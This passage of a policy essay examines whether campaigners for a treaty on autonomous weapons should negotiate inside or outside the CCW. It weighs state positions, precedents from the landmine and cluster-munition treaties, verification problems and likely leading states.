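The campaign has moved away from the CCW and back again. In 2019 it warned that states would go elsewhere if the talks failed. Before the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, Human Rights Watch asked CCW parties to agree to negotiate a protocol or, failing that, commit to negotiating in another forum. It suggested that an independent process might be the most inclusive and efficient alternative.

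The conference did not agree to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots told states to "feel confident" that public opinion, technical experts and the UN Secretary-General would support them outside the CCW. Amnesty International called for "an external process" like those on landmines and cluster munitions.

*An Agenda for Action* dropped the condition in November 2022 and called on states to leave as soon as possible. Docherty said in a statement quoted by Common Dreams (2022) that the longer the issue stayed "stuck in the current forum", the more time developers would have to perfect the weapons. Later that month, after the CCW's annual meeting, Stop Killer Robots pointed to progress elsewhere, citing a resolution of the UN Human Rights Council and a joint statement by 70 states at the General Assembly. But no government launched a separate treaty process for autonomous weapons, as Canada had for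 landmines.

By August 2024, Human Rights Watch was arguing for treaty negotiations in the General Assembly. Guterres wanted a treaty by 2026, and the organisation's *Killer Robots* page lists a press release subtitled "States Need to Open Negotiations in New Forum to Meet Deadline".

The emphasis then shifted back to Geneva. In November 2024, Stop Killer Robots called progress in the CCW "a tall order" but offered to support states that attempted it. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the parties to aim for a mandate at that November's Review Conference to negotiate a binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots asked for the same in August, but insisted that the choice of forum was "less important than starting the process itself". It added that if some states refused to join, those that still valued international law had to go ahead without them.

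Campaigners probably returned to the CCW for tactical reasons. By 2026 the convention had a nearly finished text and most parties were willing to negotiate from it, neither of which was true in 2022. Campaigners could reasonably ask for a protocol there first, since a refusal would strengthen the argument for leaving. But the consensus rule had not changed, and *An Agenda for Action* had already explained why it would probably block a protocol.

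On the day the Review Conference ended, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of AI, made one of the clearest calls to negotiate outside the convention. In its *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), its chair, Max Tegmark, urged frustrated states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard". He seems to mean the General Assembly, although he did not name it.

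Human Rights Watch does not appear to have announced since then whether it will again ask states to negotiate outside the convention. Stop Killer Robots had said in August that it would accept nothing less in 2026 than a move to negotiate a binding instrument. The November mandate fell short of that, so by the coalition's own standard, willing states should now start negotiating without the others.

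## The case for staying, and whether a treaty without the military powers would work

Two groups of governments would resist moving negotiations out of the CCW. Russia, the United States, Israel and, less consistently, India see no need for new binding rules in any forum. Others want a treaty but would rather negotiate it within the CCW, where the main developers of autonomous weapons take part.

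### The argument against new rules

Russia explained its position after voting against a General Assembly resolution in November 2024. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) says that international law is "fully applicable to LAWs and does not need to be modernized". It adds that such weapons can outperform human operators and make errors less likely, and that ethics and human rights law alone cannot justify banning a weapon.

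The United States' *Agenda item 5(e)* (2020), a statement on the challenges of autonomous weapons, puts more weight on humanitarian benefits, arguing that taking advantage of the technology can matter as much as limiting its risks. Israel told the UN Secretary-General that these weapons may serve both military necessity and humanitarian considerations. India made a similar argument in 2022 and voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject in 2023, but it was not among the five states that voted no in October 2026.

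The humanitarian argument for autonomous weapons is serious. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car that fails to stop, whereas a machine has no life to protect and can wait for clearer signs of an attack. If machines killed fewer civilians over thousands of such encounters, a ban on systems that target people would lead to more civilian deaths, and the campaign would have to rely on its objection about dignity.

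But Russia and the United States gave no evidence in their statements for the gain in accuracy they claimed. Their argument also supports strict testing. Yet in 2026 both countries were among the states that had references to predictability and reliability removed from the experts' text, which is odd if they value these weapons for making fewer mistakes.

The claim that existing law is enough has a similar weakness. The general duties to protect civilians don't specify how long a weapon may search for targets, or over how large an area, so two armies could follow very different practices and both claim to comply. Humanitarian law also regulates the use of weapons much more than their development. States created the CCW because they wanted specific rules for some weapons in addition to the general ones.

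This disagreement affected the drafting in November 2026. Løvold reports that by the Thursday of the Review Conference, one heavily qualified sentence suggested that the instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

### Reasons to stay in Geneva

Russia calls the CCW "the only optimal" platform because it brings together the states that are developing the technology and balances humanitarian concerns against defence interests. *CCW Treaty*, an archived US State Department page, also praised the CCW's mix of policy, military and technical experts.

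Some governments that say they want progress also favour staying in the CCW. In May 2025 the United Kingdom helped lead a joint statement that called the CCW "the international community's best chance to develop an outcome". *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, published by Article 36, a British group that campaigns for a treaty, argues that the statement was meant to stop states from discussing the issue elsewhere. It also points out that the United Kingdom then failed to join the 42 states that declared in September that they were ready to negotiate in the CCW. This is a fair criticism of British policy, but it does not apply to the 42 states, which included 16 NATO members and had asked for negotiations in the forum they preferred.

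The CCW's rules on landmines are perhaps the best argument for staying. China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States have never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but all six accepted the CCW's amended mines protocol of 1996. It requires anti-personnel mines to be detectable, and those scattered from aircraft or by artillery to destroy themselves. A weak rule that binds the main users could prevent more harm than a strict one that binds only states with little interest in the weapon. But states still have to obey the weak rule, and Russian forces left booby traps, which the protocol restricts, in parts of Ukraine they withdrew from in 2022.

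### The replies in *An Agenda for Action*

In *An Agenda for Action*, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic answer four concerns about leaving the CCW. Some CCW parties had said privately that a separate process might look like bad faith, especially after governments made three new proposals in Geneva in March 2022. Docherty replies that the goal matters more than the forum and that work in the CCW could continue alongside other negotiations. She also cites the guiding principles the parties agreed in 2019, which call the CCW "an appropriate framework". Russia cites the same principles to support its claim that the CCW is the only optimal forum, but the word "an" favours Docherty's reading.

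The cluster munitions talks partly support her view of parallel negotiations. After states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions outside the CCW in 2008, the CCW's parties kept negotiating a weaker protocol, which would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. The United States and other large stockpilers supported it, but the talks collapsed in 2011 because dozens of states, many of them committed to the stricter treaty, refused to endorse a lower standard. The largest stockpilers ended up with no specific limits on these weapons. An outside treaty therefore need not end work in the CCW, but it can make a compromise there harder to reach.

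The concern about bad faith is now stronger in one respect, because supporters of a treaty have agreed to two more years of talks. A government that launched a rival process early in 2027 would have to explain why it had accepted that mandate. It could answer that it had agreed to take part in the CCW's work but had never promised to work only there.

Docherty defends the legitimacy of the landmine and cluster munition treaties by pointing out that the UN Secretary-General is the depositary for both, receives the parties' reports and convenes their meetings. She also compares their membership with the CCW's. In late 2022 the CCW had 126 parties and its protocols between 96 and 119, while the landmine treaty had 164 and the cluster munition treaty 110. This is a convincing answer to the charge that such treaties lack standing, although only the landmine treaty clearly had more parties than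 the CCW. States still worried about legitimacy could choose a General Assembly process.

The reply about developers is weaker. Docherty says that more than half of the world's stockpilers of cluster munitions, and two-thirds of their producers and users, took part in the negotiations on that treaty. The share would probably be lower for autonomous weapons. According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had resisted binding rules in November 2026. Docherty adds that a treaty can do without such states, because the nuclear powers' absence from the 2017 nuclear ban talks made a stronger text possible. That is true of the text, but the treaty might still not restrain anyone who has the weapons. The developers' presence in the CCW has not produced rules that bind them either.

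On security, she argues that a treaty would address the dangers of an arms race, proliferation and faster escalation, which supporters of a treaty recognise. But a defence ministry may worry more about giving up a useful weapon while its enemy keeps it, and her answer largely overlooks this. A treaty the enemy has not joined would not remove that risk, and in 2025 this fear led several European governments to abandon the ban on landmines.

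### How non-party states have behaved

| | Landmines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed by 2022 | More than 55 million mines | Nearly 1.5 million munitions, with 178 million submunitions |
| Powers outside the treaty | China, India, Russia, United States | China, India, Russia, United States |
| Users since 2022 | Include Russia and Myanmar | Include Russia and Ukraine |
| Withdrawals by early 2026 | Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland | Lithuania |

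Human Rights Watch's destruction figures are impressive, but they mainly show that parties kept their promises. The claim that matters for autonomous weapons is that a treaty can change the behaviour of states that refuse to join. The political scientist Adam Bower defends this claim in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), arguing that the landmine treaty created a standard that influenced even powerful states that did not join.

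Some evidence supports this. More than 50 countries once produced anti-personnel mines, but in recent years the Landmine Monitor, an annual survey by campaigners, has listed only about a dozen. The United States last used these mines on a large scale in 1991, and in 2014 it limited their future use to the Korean peninsula. In 2016 Textron, then the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them after political approval for foreign sales became difficult to get. Human Rights Watch reported in 2022 that many of the 47 non-party states with stockpiles were phasing them out.

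It is difficult to say how much of this the treaties caused. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the landmine treaty, and it fought few wars afterwards in which it would have needed them. The same public campaigns could have produced both the treaty and the restraint.

The war in Ukraine was a harder test. Russia has laid mines there on a huge scale, and both sides have fired cluster munitions. The United States began supplying Ukraine with cluster munitions in 2023 and approved sending anti-personnel mines in November 2024, even though Ukraine belongs to the landmine treaty. President Trump lifted American limits on mines in 2020, President Biden restored them in 2022, and the Pentagon moved to lift them again in December 2025. These reversals suggest that the norm has some political force in Washington, but not enough to bind a government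 that wants the weapon.

Parties have also started to leave. Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster munition treaty took effect in March 2025, the first by any state. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. All five border Russia and said they needed every available means of defence. Norway also borders Russia but did not leave. Ukraine declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the landmine treaty, although a party cannot complete a withdrawal while it is at war.

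Only five of the landmine treaty's more than 160 parties left, so it has not collapsed. But these exits show that membership is least secure where the risk of invasion is greatest. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face that problem from the start. Of the five, only Finland signed the September 2025 statement in favour of negotiations.

Campaigners do have an advantage they lacked with landmines, because states find it easier to give up a weapon before their armies have bought it in bulk and trained with it, as with blinding lasers. Activists told the Associated Press that armies have used drones that strike targets independently in a few cases but have not deployed them widely. The advantage will shrink if deployment spreads while the talks continue.

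### Whether autonomous weapons are like landmines

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German political scientists, made the best-known criticism of the analogy in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021). They argued that the campaign had copied its strategy from earlier campaigns against weapons that were only superficially similar. Autonomy is a function that an army can add to many weapons, often through software, whereas a landmine is an object that people can photograph, count and destroy. Rosert and Sauer therefore urged campaigners to focus on the human role in using force rather than on a category of weapon.

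The campaign's 2019 treaty proposal included a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control. This deals with much of the problem of definition, but not with how to check compliance.

If a treaty party owned 10,000 drones that need an operator's approval for each target, a software update could remove that step overnight, and nobody outside the army could see the difference. Evidence would also be scarce after an attack. Investigators can usually identify a landmine from its remains, but the wreckage of a drone that chose its own target may look just like that of a piloted drone.

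Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who support a ban, proposed a partial solution in 2013. For each attack, the weapon system would store the sensor data and the operator's commands, and calculate a short digital code from that record. The state would deposit the code with an international body but keep the record secret. If a dispute arose, the state would hand over the record, and inspectors would recalculate the code. Any change to the record would produce a different code, so inspectors could tell if the state had altered the evidence.

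This would detect a forged record, but not an attack that the army never recorded. It would also require states to admit inspectors after a suspicious strike, which they might refuse in wartime. States that had not joined the treaty would not take part.

Supporters can reply that the earlier treaties do not depend on close inspection either. Parties to the landmine and cluster munition treaties report to the UN Secretary-General, while campaigners and journalists look for violations. This works reasonably well when a violation leaves physical traces and brings little military benefit. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a less encouraging precedent, because it has no inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining.

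Autonomous weapons may also be harder to give up than mines were. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, but a drone that finds its own targets can continue without that link. One operator could launch many such drones at once. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said drones of all kinds caused most of the year's casualties in Ukraine.

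The proposed treaty would still leave armies some of that advantage. An operator could pick out a vehicle and let the drone follow it even after losing contact with the drone, and armies could keep drones that search for tanks, within limits. They would mainly give up drones that search for people, and would have to decide how much they needed those. The landmine treaty remains a useful precedent for that narrower ban, though not for verifying it.

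### Who would lead and who would join

A new treaty would not need many members to take effect. The landmine treaty required 40 ratifications, the cluster munition treaty 30 and the nuclear weapons ban 50, and more than 70 states have backed negotiations on autonomous weapons. But backing talks in the CCW commits a government to much less than joining a treaty that its allies reject. The nuclear ban passed with 122 votes in 2017, and five years later 68 states had joined it.

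American allies might join an autonomous weapons treaty even if the United States did not, as most NATO members did with the cluster munition treaty. The nuclear ban is a less hopeful precedent, since no NATO member has joined it. The cluster munition treaty has a clause allowing joint operations with non-party states, which helped allies join. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably need a similar clause, but its parties could then end up relying on an ally's prohibited drones.

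Potential leaders are easy to identify. Løvold named seven countries as sponsors of the October 2026 proposal, and all but Panama belonged to the core group behind at least one of the three earlier treaties. Austria, Ireland and Mexico belonged to all three core groups. Norway, which started the cluster munition process, was not one of the seven, but according to Løvold it told the General Assembly's First Committee that month that it wanted "a strong negotiation mandate for prohibitions and regulations". Canada, which started the landmine process, was not one of the seven or on the 2025 list of 42 states.

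All seven governments had asked for a protocol inside the CCW, so their experience does not mean that they are ready to leave. Belgium had warned in October that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the convention. Pakistan told the Review Conference that it faced a decision that "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention". Neither government promised in these statements to start negotiations elsewhere.

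Since the conference, the calls to move the talks out of the CCW have come from outside government. Løvold wrote that states serious about protecting people would now have to pursue rules elsewhere. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Løvold that the outcome "calls into question the viability of the current negotiating framework". Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, complained of "pushing the can down the road for two more years", but the Associated Press did not quote her calling for a new forum. Human Rights Watch called the result "disappointing", according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).

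Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, was more cautious. He told Deen that the states most committed to binding rules were increasingly prepared to seek them outside the CCW if it remained blocked. In his view, an "Oslo Process" like the one on cluster munitions depends on whether the 2027–2028 talks produce meaningful results and, if they don't, on whether the pro-treaty majority is willing to change forum. He was speaking for himself and named no government that had decided to do so.

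Rauf also said many delegations now see the European Union as hypocritical because it speaks forcefully about Ukraine but says relatively little about Gaza and the attacks on Iran. If that is right, a core group made up mainly of European governments would struggle to attract wide membership. Brazil, Mexico and Panama would matter as much as Austria or Ireland, and the group would need members from Africa and Asia, since none of the seven sponsors came from either.

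Waiting until 2028 would let supporters show that they had given the CCW every chance, and might persuade governments that still insist on negotiating in Geneva. It would also give armies two more years to buy the weapons. Supporters don't have to wait that long, because the General Assembly meets every autumn and could vote to open negotiations in 2027 if Russia or the United States obstructed the first year of talks.
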